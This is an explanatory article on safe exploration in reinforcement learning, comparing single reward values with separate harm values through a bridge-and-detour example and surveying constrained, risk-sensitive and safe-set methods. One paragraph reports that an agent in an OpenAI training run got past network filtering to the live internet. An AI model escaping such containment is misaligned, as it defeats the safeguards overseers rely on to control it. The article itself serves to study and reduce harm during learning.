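# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning with separate values for reward and harm

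## Why learning by trial causes harm, and why one value function can hide it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or a robot) learns how to act from the results of its own actions. It tries something, receives a number that scores the result, and does more of whatever scored well, without being told the right answers. An agent that learns by trial which actions are harmful has to take some of them first. Safe exploration means keeping that harm small while the agent is still learning. One approach has the agent learn two estimates instead of the usual one. It predicts future reward and future harm separately, so that a high estimate of harm can hold back an action even when the predicted reward is large.

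### The learner and its values

At each step the agent is in a state, such as a position on a map. It takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number and may be negative, along with a new state. Its policy is the rule, often probabilistic, by which it chooses an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the largest return, which is the sum of all future rewards. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 can make distant rewards count for less in that sum. A value function estimates how much of some quantity will follow from a state, or from an action taken in a state. In the standard case the quantity is reward, and Q(s, a) is the estimate for action a in state s.

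Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, corrects this estimate after each step. Mahajan (2025), in *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, gives the rule in its usual form:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α δ

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The prediction error δ is the difference between the value function's prediction and the estimate made after the next step. The learning rate α sets how much each error changes the estimate.

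The maximum matters for safety because it values each action as if the agent will always take the best-valued action from the next step on, whereas an agent that is still exploring often does something else. If the agent walks off a ledge while exploring, the action that took it over the edge loses value, but the actions that brought it to the ledge do not.

Exploration itself usually involves chance. Under the softmax rule the agent chooses action a with probability

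P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

where the sum runs over all available actions b and τ is the temperature. A high temperature makes the choice nearly even, and a low one makes the agent take the best-valued action almost every time. A still simpler rule, ε-greedy, has the agent take a random action in a small fraction ε of cases. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remark that most such methods are "blind to the risk of actions". Softmax does steer away from actions with low values, but only once the agent has learned that the values are low.

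### A bridge and a detour

Suppose an agent at a fork wants to reach a goal that gives a reward of 10. Each step gives a reward of −0.5. The agent can take a ten-step detour, which always reaches the goal, or a two-step bridge. On one bridge crossing in ten, the agent falls at the last step, which ends the trip without the goal reward. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), so a value is the expected sum of rewards.

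Without a penalty for falling, the detour is worth 10 − 10 × 0.5 = 5 and the bridge is worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 × 0.5 = 8. To discourage falls, the designer subtracts 20 points for each one, which lowers the bridge's value by 0.1 × 20 = 2 points.

| | Detour | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10 | 2 |
| Chance of a fall | 0 | 0.10 |
| Reward value without a penalty | 5 | 8 |
| Value with a fall penalty of 20 | 5 | 6 |
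| Value with a fall penalty of 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Value with a fall penalty of 40 | 5 | 4 |

With a penalty of 20, an agent that maximises the single sum takes the bridge and falls on one trip in ten for as long as it operates. The learning algorithm is working correctly, because the bridge is the better route by the figures it received. The two routes tie at a penalty of 30, and above that the agent takes the detour.

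Whether 20 is too low depends on what a fall does. If it only scuffs the casing, 20 may be higher than necessary. A single value function is enough for the final choice if the designer knows the right exchange rate between goals and falls. Often the designer doesn't know it, and then the sum hides the risk of a fall. A third route of eight steps with no risk would also be worth 6, because 10 − 8 × 0.5 = 6. An agent that stores only the 6 cannot tell this harmless path from the bridge, where it falls one time in ten. An agent that stores reward and fall probability separately, as (8, 0.10) for the bridge and (6, 0) for the path, can tell them apart and reweigh them if someone later decides that falls matter more.

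Averages hide rare disasters in larger problems too. García and Fernández reproduce a three-state example that Heger devised in 1994, in which one policy's expected return is one point higher than another's, but its worst outcome is 266 points lower. An agent that maximises expected return chooses the first policy.

The prediction errors on the bridge show how this blurring happens from trip to trip. With the penalty at 20, the last step of the bridge has a true value of 6.5. A safe crossing yields 9.5 at that step, an error of +3, while a fall yields −20.5, an error of −27. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single fall lowers the estimate from 6.5 to 3.8. The goal rewards from six safe crossings in a row then raise it back to almost exactly 6.5, so the estimate no longer shows that a fall happened.

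Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, argue for a separate memory of punishment for this reason, which they call "un-erasable". The term is somewhat too strong for a learned estimate, since safe crossings also lower an estimate of harm. But no amount of reward at the far end can cancel the separate estimate, whereas reward does cancel harm when the two are summed into one value.

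### Safe in the end and safe along the way

A heavier penalty for falling can make the detour the better choice, but the agent learns about the penalty only by falling. With a penalty of 40, the bridge is worth 4 and the detour is worth 5, so the best policy takes the detour and never falls. Before the agent has learned anything, however, all its values are equal, so softmax sends it over the bridge on half its trips, and one trip in twenty ends in a fall. Each safe crossing returns 9 points, far more than the detour, and the chance of seven safe crossings in a row is nearly one half. Until the first fall, the agent's experience therefore favors the bridge, however large the penalty. Even once the values are exactly right, a softmax agent with a temperature of 1 still takes the bridge on 27% of its trips and falls on about 2.7% of all trips.

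Safe exploration therefore means behaving safely during learning, which is separate from ending up with a safe policy. García and Fernández's definition of safe reinforcement learning covers both, since it requires reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". If all the training takes place in a simulator, only the finished policy can hurt anybody. Their survey considers the learning phase because some robots learn on the real machine, where any crash during training is physical.

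In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) measured cost both during training and in the final policies. They trained five algorithms on small navigation tasks in which an agent tries to get close to the centre of a circle and incurs a cost of 1 for every step that touches a forbidden zone. On the easiest task, SAC-Lag, which adjusts the weight of its cost penalty as it learns, finished with a policy that incurred no cost. TRPO-Lag adjusts its penalty in the same way but uses a different learning method, and its final policy averaged a cost of 11.61 per episode against a permitted 5. Yet over a million steps of training, both algorithms averaged a cost of 0.11 per step, or roughly one contact every nine steps. A real robot would have touched forbidden zones about equally often while training with either algorithm, even though only SAC-Lag's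 final policy looked safe. On the next task, SAC-Lag again finished with a lower cost than TRPO-Lag, but its worst unbroken stretches of costly steps were longer in each third of training. With only three runs per algorithm, the exact figures deserve little weight, but the final scores are a poor guide to how much harm occurred during training.

Harm during training also occurs with the most advanced models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got past the network filtering between it and the live internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models (Business Standard, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). It resumed training them on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI said that the reward signal already penalised this behaviour,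 but such a penalty can only follow the act.

### The safety-efficiency trade-off

An agent could avoid every fall by never stepping onto the bridge, but it can only learn by crossing that the bridge has a reward value of 8 and fails one time in ten. Thirty crossings cause three falls on average, and even then the agent's estimate of the risk has a standard error of more than 5 percentage points. Reducing harm during learning therefore tends to slow learning. This conflict is called the safety-efficiency trade-off, where efficiency means sample efficiency, or how few interactions with the environment the agent needs. In their simulations, Mahajan and colleagues measure safety by the total pain an agent accumulates over 1,000 episodes, and efficiency by the total number of steps it takes to reach the goal in those episodes.

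The better-known exploration-exploitation dilemma in reinforcement learning is the choice between trying something uncertain and taking the best option found so far. Mahajan and colleagues call the safety-efficiency dilemma a special case of it in which danger is present, but they distinguish the two sharply by whether losses can be recovered. Most solutions to the exploration-exploitation dilemma measure all outcomes on a single scale, so later gains can make up for early losses.

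With a penalty of 20 for falling off the bridge, an agent that falls on its first trip scores −21. The detour would have given it 5, so it is 26 points behind. Each later trip over the bridge earns on average one point more than the detour, so after 26 such trips the agent has broken even, and the fall was worth it if judged only by the single sum.

This reasoning holds only if the 26 trips take place, and they won't if the fall wrecks the robot. It also helps little if the fall injures a bystander, because reaching the goal on time later does not compensate that person. Mahajan and colleagues have such cases in mind when they write about "incommensurable" outcomes, damage that builds up past recovery, and an agent that dies before it can benefit from what it learned. With a separate value for harm, a designer could limit losses during early learning, however large the expected reward. An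 agent that respects the limit would still miss whatever it could have learned by exceeding it.

### Two places to intervene

García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning methods into two families. The first changes the objective so that the best policy is by definition more careful. For example, the agent might maximise its worst outcome, balance return against a measure of risk, or maximise return subject to a limit on some cost. The second keeps the objective and changes exploration, which is how the agent picks actions while it gathers experience.

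A designer can use outside knowledge to change how the agent explores, by starting it with a reasonable policy, supplying demonstrations, or letting a teacher step in with advice. The winning entry in the helicopter-control task of a 2009 competition took the first approach, starting its search from neural networks that copied error-free teachers. Alternatively, the agent can learn a measure of risk as it explores and use it to adjust the probabilities of its actions.

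Both families can use separate harm values. At the fork, an agent could maximise reward subject to falling on no more than 5% of trips, which changes the problem it solves. Or it could keep its old objective and, during training only, refuse any action whose estimated chance of a fall exceeds 5%. Both agents need to estimate the chance of falling separately from the reward. The boundary between the families isn't sharp, as García and Fernández acknowledge, because an agent with a different objective will also explore differently. Even so, Mahajan still organises the field this way ten years later.

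### Where separate values came from

In engineering, the idea of separate values for reward and harm grew out of dissatisfaction with expected return. Heger's 1994 variant of Q-learning still kept one value per action, but that value was a lower bound on the return rather than an estimate of its average. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) treated the probability of entering an error state as a separate quantity and weighed it against the return. In Gehring and Precup (2013), the agent also learned how large its prediction errors tended to be for each action, and favoured predictable actions when exploring. This error estimate is only a rough stand-in for harm, because an unexpectedly good outcome raises it as much as an unexpectedly bad one.

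Engineers also had a more practical reason to use separate quantities. Eckel and colleagues give the example of a heating system, where it is easier to minimise energy use subject to a comfort requirement than to design one reward that weights both correctly.

Research on fear and pain led to a similar division, based on animal behaviour. Psychologists distinguish instrumental actions, which an animal chooses for their learned consequences, from Pavlovian responses, which a state triggers because it predicts something good or bad. The two can conflict. In conditioned suppression, which Kamin and colleagues studied in 1963, a signal that predicts a shock makes an animal work less for a reward. In experiments published by Williams and Williams in 1969, pigeons kept pecking a lit key that they associated with food, even though each peck cancelled the food. A single value function that only added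 up gains and losses would have trouble producing the pigeons' behaviour, because pecking loses them food and gains them nothing.

Mahajan also notes that the pain system has layers, from spinal reflexes through learned withdrawal to deliberate avoidance, and argues that its motivational parts are more than the reward system with the sign reversed. Elfwing and Seymour (2017) and Bach and Dayan (2017) had already suggested combining distinct systems of this kind in one decision-maker. Brains keep fear separate from reward, but this is weak evidence that machines should, because the separation might be a leftover of evolution. Mahajan and colleagues addressed that doubt in simulation, using an agent whose learned fear has less influence as outcomes become more predictable.

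## Choosing what counts as harm, and what caution costs in learning speed

Before learning starts, a designer who wants an agent to estimate harm separately from reward has to choose a cost function and a rule that turns its costs into a limit. The cost function c(s, a) gives the amount of harm the agent incurs when it takes action a in state s.

On the bridge, the simplest cost function is 1 for a fall and 0 for everything else. It gives the same cost to a fall that scuffs the robot's casing and a fall that injures a bystander, so a designer who cares about the difference has to assign them different costs. The designer also has to choose the limit on total cost just as carefully. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots steer around hazards. Every unsafe step had a cost of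 1 and the limit for an episode was 20, so a robot could spend 15 steps inside a hazard and still count as safe.

### Four limits on harm

The most common formulation is a budget on expected total cost. Researchers call it a constrained Markov decision process, after the standard model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent solves

maximise E[Σ r(s, a)] subject to E[Σ c(s, a)] ≤ d

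where both sums run over the steps of a trip and d is the budget. With a budget of 0.05 falls per trip, the agent at the fork can take the bridge on half its trips, since 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. It then earns 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5 points per trip. But the budget limits only an average. If the agent crosses on 50 of 100 trips, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%.

If a single fall wrecks the robot, it makes more sense to limit the probability of ever failing:

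P(at least one failure in N trips) ≤ δ

For a single trip this is the same as the budget, because the agent can fall only once and the expected number of falls equals the chance of a fall. Over 100 trips, a limit of 0.05 is far stricter. An agent that decides at random on each trip can take the bridge only about once in 195 trips. If the same limit covers 1,000 trips, the agent can take it only about once in 1,950. The designer therefore has to choose the period N as carefully as the probability δ.

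A worst-case criterion ignores probabilities altogether. Heger's variant of Q-learning applied it to the return. Control engineers usually apply it to a set F of failure states and ask from which states the agent can stay out of F:

K = {s : some policy that starts in s never enters F}

This set is called the viability kernel. When chance is involved, "never" has to cover every possible outcome. The fork belongs to the kernel because the detour is safe, but the rule bars the bridge, and would bar it even if it failed only once in a million crossings. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a graded version that gives each state a number instead of a yes or no. The number is the smallest distance to F along the path that stays as far from F as possible.

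Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the average and the worst case. It is the average of the worst share α of outcomes. For a return G,

CVaR_α(G) = max over ν of {ν − E[max(ν − G, 0)]/α}

With the penalty of 20 for a fall, the worst 5% of crossings are all falls, each worth −21, so the bridge's CVaR at 5% is −21. The worst 20% are half falls and half safe crossings, and average −6. The worst 50% average 3. The detour's CVaR is 5 at every α, and the bridge's is higher only when α exceeds 75%. These figures depend on the penalty of 20. A designer who is unsure of that number can apply CVaR to the costs alone.

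| Criterion | Limit | Use of the bridge | Reward value per trip, without a penalty | Chance of a fall in 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.05 falls per trip | 1 trip in 2 | 6.5 | 99.5% |
| Probability of ever failing | 5% in 100 trips | 1 trip in 195 | 5.02 | 5% |
| Worst case | No possible fall | Never | 5 | 0 |
| CVaR of the return | Best average over the worst 5% | Never | 5 | 0 |

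Wachi and colleagues object to limits on the average because one violation can end a mission, as with a rover on Mars. They prove that three common formulations, including a total cost that must stay within budget on every episode, can be rewritten as a limit on each single step. For a total budget, the limit at each step is whatever remains of the budget:

b′ = (b − c)/γ

Here b is the current limit, c the cost just incurred, b′ the next limit and γ the discount factor for costs. The agent can then check one step at a time instead of predicting the cost of a whole trip. However, it may arrive in a state where every available action would exceed the limit. The result also doesn't cover limits on expected cost, which most deep-learning algorithms use, or limits on CVaR.

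### One large penalty

A designer could instead keep a single reward and subtract a very large penalty for failure. At the fork, a penalty above 30 is enough, and raising it further has no downside, because an agent that never falls never incurs it.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a general version of this for systems without randomness. They assume that a system which has left the viability kernel fails within at most T steps. There is then a finite threshold p\* such that, for every penalty above it, each optimal policy avoids failure wherever failure is avoidable, and also earns as much as the best safe policy. In discrete time, a sufficient threshold is

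p\* = [R_U (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min] / γ^T

R_U is the largest reward per step outside the kernel, so the first term bounds the reward the agent can collect between leaving the kernel and failing. R_out is the largest reward for a step that ends outside the kernel, and R_in is the smallest reward for a step that ends inside it. V_min is the value of the best safe policy from the worst starting state in the kernel. The bracket therefore bounds what the agent could gain by leaving.

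The figure in the bracket is divided by γ^T because the penalty may arrive T steps later, after discounting has shrunk it. With γ = 0.9, the penalty has to be about 8 times the figure in the bracket if the failure is 20 steps away, and nearly 38,000 times if it is 100 steps away. An agent that discounts heavily may thus need an enormous penalty even when the unsafe action offers only a modest gain in reward.

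The theorem describes the policy an agent follows once its values are exact. It does not prevent the falls from which the agent learns those values. Massiani and colleagues say they do not study safe learning. They also warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble, so the smallest sufficient penalty is preferable in practice. However, they cite a benchmark on Safety Gym tasks in which penalty methods satisfied the constraints and outperformed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a well-known algorithm that handles harm separately from reward.

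A penalty is less suitable when the designer will tolerate some risk. With a budget of 0.05 falls per trip, the best policy takes the bridge half the time, but no penalty makes the agent prefer that policy to all others. The agent always crosses if the penalty is below 30 and never crosses if it is above 30. At exactly 30, every mixture of the two routes is optimal, including crossing on every trip. Massiani and colleagues construct a similar two-action example and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk.

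Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, try to spare the designer the choice of a penalty by letting the agent learn it. They argue that a single reward is enough for safety if the penalty is right. Their formula for the reward on entering an unsafe state is

R̄ = min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) D/C}

R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest rewards in the task. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time to the end of an episode under any policy that eventually ends it. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of ending safely. With any reward below R̄, the optimal policy provably minimizes the probability of an unsafe ending, whatever the task rewards between R_min and R_max.

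They also claim the converse, that any milder penalty leaves the optimal policy unsafe. The bridge is a counterexample. It has a diameter of 10, a controllability of 0.1, and rewards from −0.5 for an ordinary step to 9.5 for the step that reaches the goal. The formula therefore gives a penalty of (−0.5 − 9.5) × 10/0.1 = −1,000, but −31 is enough to make the optimal policy safe.

The algorithm sets the penalty to the gap between the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated so far, without calculating D or C. This amounts to setting C to 1. On the bridge, the penalty would start near 10. The bridge is still worth about 7 at that penalty, so the agent would keep crossing unless a run of early falls pushed its value estimates far below zero. Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect the penalty to grow with each accident in random environments, and in their small grid world with lava it did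 grow as the agent's moves became less reliable.

They also tested the learned penalty on a harder version of a Safety Gym task, in which any collision ends the episode. Over ten runs, it led to a much lower failure rate than CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian or plain TRPO, which TRPO-Lagrangian builds on. The other three methods earned higher returns but kept causing collisions, even though CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, which handle costs separately, had a cost limit of zero. So a single reward can prevent accidents better than a separate cost in practice, at least where every accident is final and equally bad. The method applies only to such accidents, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that it does not yet distinguish breaking a vase from hitting a baby. It also learned its penalty from collisions that had already happened.

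### Why the agent needs a safe place to start

A separate harm value that begins empty has the same problem. Suppose the left path leads to a broken bridge in one world, and the right path does in another. Before its first step, the agent has seen nothing that differs between the two worlds, so it goes left with the same probability in both. In at least one world, it takes the dangerous path with a probability of one half or more. A better algorithm cannot remove this risk unless the agent has some information in advance or a third option that it already knows to be safe.

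In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) call safety throughout learning a "mission impossible" for an agent with no prior information. Their algorithm, SWEET, starts with a policy whose expected cost is below the budget by a known margin κ. Many engineering systems already have such a policy because people have run them by fixed rules or under expert guidance.

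Other algorithms start from different knowledge. In *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), the agent has a set of safe policies, which might come from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. Wachi and colleagues give their algorithm, MASE, an emergency stop that returns the agent to its starting state from anywhere. Before each step, MASE adds a margin for uncertainty to the estimated harm of every action and keeps only the actions whose total is within the limit. If none is left, it stops the episode and penalises the action that led there. MASE therefore applies the penalty before a violation, whereas an ordinary penalty for failure comes after one.

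An emergency stop is easy to recover from in a simulator. With a real robot, a person may have to walk over and carry it back, which is impossible on Mars. Wachi and colleagues suggest that in such cases the agent should learn a policy for returning to the start, but they leave this to future work.

Sometimes the agent acquires its prior knowledge by unsafe means. When As and colleagues applied ActSafe to tasks in which the agent sees only camera images, they first let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps without requiring it to be safe. These steps made up less than 5% of all the data, and they compare them to a supervised phase in a controlled setting. The comparison is fair if a supervisor can prevent damage, but otherwise this phase includes the accidents that safe exploration is supposed to avoid.

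### How a safe set grows, and where it stops

From a safe start, an agent can extend what it knows to be safe if danger changes gradually from one place to the next. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use the example of a Mars rover on a grid. The rover knows where each move leads, but not which cells are safe. Each cell s has a safety score g(s), which must be at least h, and the score changes by no more than L per unit of distance. From noisy measurements, the rover calculates a lower bound l(s′) on the score of a cell s′ that it already considers safe. It can then certify another cell s if

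l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h

In their experiments L is 0.08, so a cell whose lower bound is 0.2 above the limit certifies every cell within a distance of 2.5 cells. The rover must also be able to reach the new cell and return from it through certified cells, because a cell can be safe even if every exit from it leads over a cliff.

The algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, also keeps a second, optimistic set of cells that might still be safe. Of the certified cells that border these uncertain ones, it picks the one with the least certain score, sends the rover there to take a measurement, and updates both sets. Murali and colleagues prove that this phase ends after at most D × S × N moves, where D is the longest route the rover may need between two certified cells, S is the number of cells, and N is the number of measurements that make a score precise enough. Afterwards the rover collects reward, but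 only inside the certified set.

With high probability, the rover never enters an unsafe cell. The guarantee for reward is weaker. In the experiments, where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the largest possible value is 100, the final policy's value can fall short of the best safe policy's by a little more than 16. The bound compares the policy only with policies that stay in the safe space.

Certifying more states as safe can greatly increase reward. On real terrain data from Mars with randomly generated rewards, CoLSafe-MDP reached a mean reward of 0.981, against 0.567 for an older method that certified far fewer cells. Murali and colleagues report 1,979 and 674 safe states, but they describe the map as a 40 by 40 grid, which has only 1,600 cells, so the larger figure cannot be a count of distinct cells. The older method also had a rule for ending its exploration early, which may explain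 part of the difference. CoLSafe-MDP needs more moves than the older method to expand the safe set, but much less computing time.

Yarden As and colleagues prove a similar result for ActSafe, which works with whole policies instead of cells. The agent learns a model of how its actions change the state and keeps every version of the model that fits the data. A policy counts as safe if even the worst plausible version predicts harm within the budget. Among the safe policies, the agent first tries those that lead where the model is most uncertain, and only later pursues reward. Its final policy is nearly optimal among those it can reach by expanding the starting set of safe policies. If other safe policies lie beyond a stretch of unsafe ones, the agent may never reach them, however good they are.

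This can happen at the fork. An agent that tolerates no risk of falling and knows only that the detour is safe will never cross the bridge. If someone had repaired the bridge so that it never fails, crossing it would be worth 10 − 2 × 0.5 = 9, and the agent would lose 4 points on every trip by taking the detour. The agent could use data from the detour to correct this only if the detour resembled the bridge in some measurable way.

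Deliberate expansion reduces such losses. In navigation tasks where only reaching the goal earned a reward, ActSafe did much better than a version that pursued reward from the start. On pendulum and cart-pole, two standard balancing tasks, ActSafe caused no harm during ten episodes of exploration, while a version that relied on its average model did, but ActSafe ended with a lower reward.

### Nearly free, or exponentially expensive

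Theoretical results on how much caution slows learning range from almost no slowdown to an exponential one. The most favourable result, from Huang and colleagues, is for reward-free exploration, where the agent first explores without any reward and must then be able to find a good policy for any reward it is given. Their algorithm, SWEET, allows only policies whose estimated harm, plus an allowance for error, stays within the limit. It repeatedly runs the allowed policy for which its model's estimates are most uncertain, until the model is accurate enough for every policy.

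Because the budget applies to expected cost, the agent can sometimes take a route it knows nothing about. With a budget of 0.05 falls per trip and the detour as its safe policy, an agent at the fork that can't rule out a fall on every crossing can still cross on one trip in twenty, since 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. As its estimate of the risk improves, it can cross more often, up to half the time.

At the starting rate, the agent would need 600 trips to make 30 crossings, with three expected falls. An agent without a budget would need only 30 trips. The budget spreads the falls over more trips but doesn't reduce the number the agent needs to learn the risk equally well. Huang and colleagues guarantee "zero constraint violation" with high probability, but all three falls could happen without breaking that guarantee, because the budget limits only the expected harm of each trip.

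Let H be the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the permitted loss of reward in the final policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, SWEET needs at most

H S² A / ε² episodes without any constraint, and

(H S² A / Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²) episodes with safe exploration

where Δ is the difference between the budget and the expected cost of the safest policy. Both expressions grow in the same way as the environment gets larger or the required precision increases. This is what "nearly no additional" in the paper's title refers to, and it treats Δ as a constant. At the fork, Δ is 0.05 and 1/Δ² is 400. These are upper bounds, so the actual slowdown may be much smaller, but a factor of 400 is hardly negligible to someone who runs the robot.

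The margin matters even more in their second algorithm, which handles state spaces too large to list. The algorithm has to take some actions at random, and only the safe policy's margin κ allows for them. One term of the algorithm's bound grows with 1/κ⁴, which is 160,000 for κ = 0.05.

A quantity like Δ often appears in less favourable results too. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, compare two requirements on the final policy. If the policy may exceed the budget slightly, the agent needs about S A/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, no more than without a constraint. If the policy must stay strictly within the budget, the agent needs about S A/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²), and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. Here ζ is the largest margin by which any policy satisfies the constraint, so it plays the same role as Δ. Their agent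 learns by querying a simulator in any state, so it harms nobody while it learns, and the extra samples are needed to ensure that the final policy stays within the budget.

The two papers therefore agree more than they first appear to. Caution slows learning only a little when some policy stays well within the harm limit, but the slowdown grows steeply as that margin shrinks. Caution also appears to slow learning less in reward-free exploration, because an agent that must prepare for any reward has to explore nearly everything anyway.

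Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion because they change the objective. Their agent maximises (1/β) log E[exp(βG)] instead of working within a budget. For negative β, this objective gives bad returns exponentially more weight than good ones. They measure regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy under the same objective. Their lower bound on regret grows exponentially with the strength of the risk aversion and the length of the episode, for any algorithm whose regret otherwise grows with the square root of time.

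The fork shows where the exponential comes from. With β = −1 and the penalty of 20, a fall contributes e²¹, or about 1.3 billion, to the average, while a safe crossing contributes almost nothing. The agent should prefer the bridge only if the chance of a fall is below about five in a trillion. It would need hundreds of billions of crossings without a fall to confirm such a small risk by experience alone. An agent with a budget of 0.05 only has to distinguish risks of a few percent, which takes dozens or hundreds of crossings.

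Some guarantees leave out the period when caution reduces reward the most. For a version of MASE that uses a linear-style model with d features, Wachi and colleagues prove that regret over T episodes grows no faster than H√(d³(T − t\*)), up to constants and logarithms. The bound counts regret only from episode t\*, when the agent's estimates of harm have become accurate enough, so it excludes the reward lost before then.

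Caution can lower the final reward as well as slow learning. In two Safety Gym tasks, MASE stayed within the safety limit in every episode, while CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian repeatedly exceeded it, but MASE's final policies earned less reward. Wachi and colleagues attribute this to the emergency stop. When the uncertainty margin is too wide, the stop ends harmless episodes that the agent would have learned from.

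## Learning a separate harm value

Once a designer has chosen a cost function and a limit, the agent has to predict how much harm an action will cause before taking it. Two deep-learning algorithms learn this prediction with the same update. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) adopted SQRL's harm value and added a second policy that steers the agent away from danger.

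### Working back from a failure

Let c be 1 if the current state is a failure and 0 otherwise, and suppose that a failure ends the trip. A failed state then has a harm value of 1. In any other state harm can only come later, so the harm value is the expected value at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor γ. One equation covers both cases:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ the action the agent takes there. The agent doesn't know the expectation, so it corrects its estimate from single steps, as in Q-learning:

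δ = c + (1 − c) γ Q_risk(s′, a′) − Q_risk(s, a)

Q_risk(s, a) ← Q_risk(s, a) + α δ

This update does not include the reward for reaching the goal. The factor (1 − c) stops the sum at the first failure, so the value never exceeds 1. With γ = 1, the value is the probability that the agent will fail at some point.

If a failure is certain and three steps away, the failed state has a value of 1, the state before it γ, the one before that γ², and the current state γ³. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the three states before the failure have values of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. With γ = 0.5, the values are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

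The discount therefore determines how early a warning comes. Suppose the agent refuses any action whose harm value is above a threshold of 0.2. With a discount of 0.9, the harm value exceeds the threshold 15 steps before an inevitable failure. With 0.5, it does so only 2 steps before, which is too late for a vehicle that needs 10 steps to brake. SQRL's default settings, a discount of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1, give 6 steps of warning. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned both numbers for each task, and their settings give 2 steps in a maze and up to 8 in a task where a robot arm has to lift a block while another arm moves through the workspace.

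Uncertain harm produces a weaker warning signal. A fall from the bridge has a probability of 0.10 and comes two steps after the fork, so discounting further reduces an already small number.

| Discount | Certain failure three steps away | Taking the bridge at the fork | Last step of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.081 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.343 | 0.049 | 0.07 |
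| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

A designer who wants at most a 5% chance of a fall might set the threshold at 0.05. With a discount of 0.7, the agent is allowed to step onto the bridge, because 0.049 is just below the threshold, but not to take the last step. With a discount of 0.5, no step exceeds the threshold, and the agent crosses with a 10% risk of falling. A threshold on a discounted harm value therefore does not limit the probability of failure, even if the agent has learned the value perfectly.

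A discount of 1 would solve this problem but make nearly every state look dangerous. An exploring agent with a 1% chance of failing at each step has a 63% chance of failing within 100 steps, wherever it is now. With a discount of 0.9, the same agent's harm value is about 0.08, low enough for truly dangerous states to stand out. Thananjeyan and colleagues saw this effect in maps of their learned values. A higher discount made the values rise more gradually on the way to an obstacle, but too high a discount spread them so widely that safe and unsafe states were hard to tell apart.

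### Whose behaviour the number assumes

The harm value of an action also depends on what the agent will do afterwards. A designer can assume that the agent will keep following its current task policy, that it will be as careful as possible, or that it will do the most harmful thing available. Under the first assumption, the update averages Q_risk(s′, a′) over the actions the task policy would choose. Under the second, it uses the minimum over all next actions, and under the third, it uses the maximum.

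Suppose the agent is one step before the fork and its task policy takes the bridge half the time. Without discounting, the harm values are:

| Action | Current task policy | Most careful policy | Most harmful policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the fork | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Take the bridge | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Take the detour | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are the same under every assumption because the agent has nothing left to decide once it has chosen a route. The first row differs, even though walking to the fork hurts nobody. With a threshold of 0.03, an agent that assumes it will keep following its current policy would refuse to go to the fork and never reach the safe detour that starts there. An agent that assumes it will act carefully would go to the fork and reject only the bridge.

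Assuming that the agent will act carefully later can also make a state look too safe. On a narrow ledge, the most careful policy never steps off, so the harm value is 0, but an agent that takes a random action one time in twenty can still fall. The value is accurate only if something, such as a rule that blocks risky actions, will keep the agent's later actions careful. The viability kernel and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability rely on the same assumption, since both are defined by what the best available policy could still avoid. Without discounting, a harm value of 1 under this assumption means the state is a dead end, from which no policy can avoid failure.

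Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over next actions, so a programmer who copies its update and replaces reward with harm can accidentally learn the value of the most harmful policy. MaxPain, which Elfwing and Seymour proposed in 2017, uses this maximum deliberately. The maximum is a cautious choice when nobody can predict how the agent will behave. But an agent that is trying to crash can do so from almost anywhere, so with a high discount factor most states get a high harm value.

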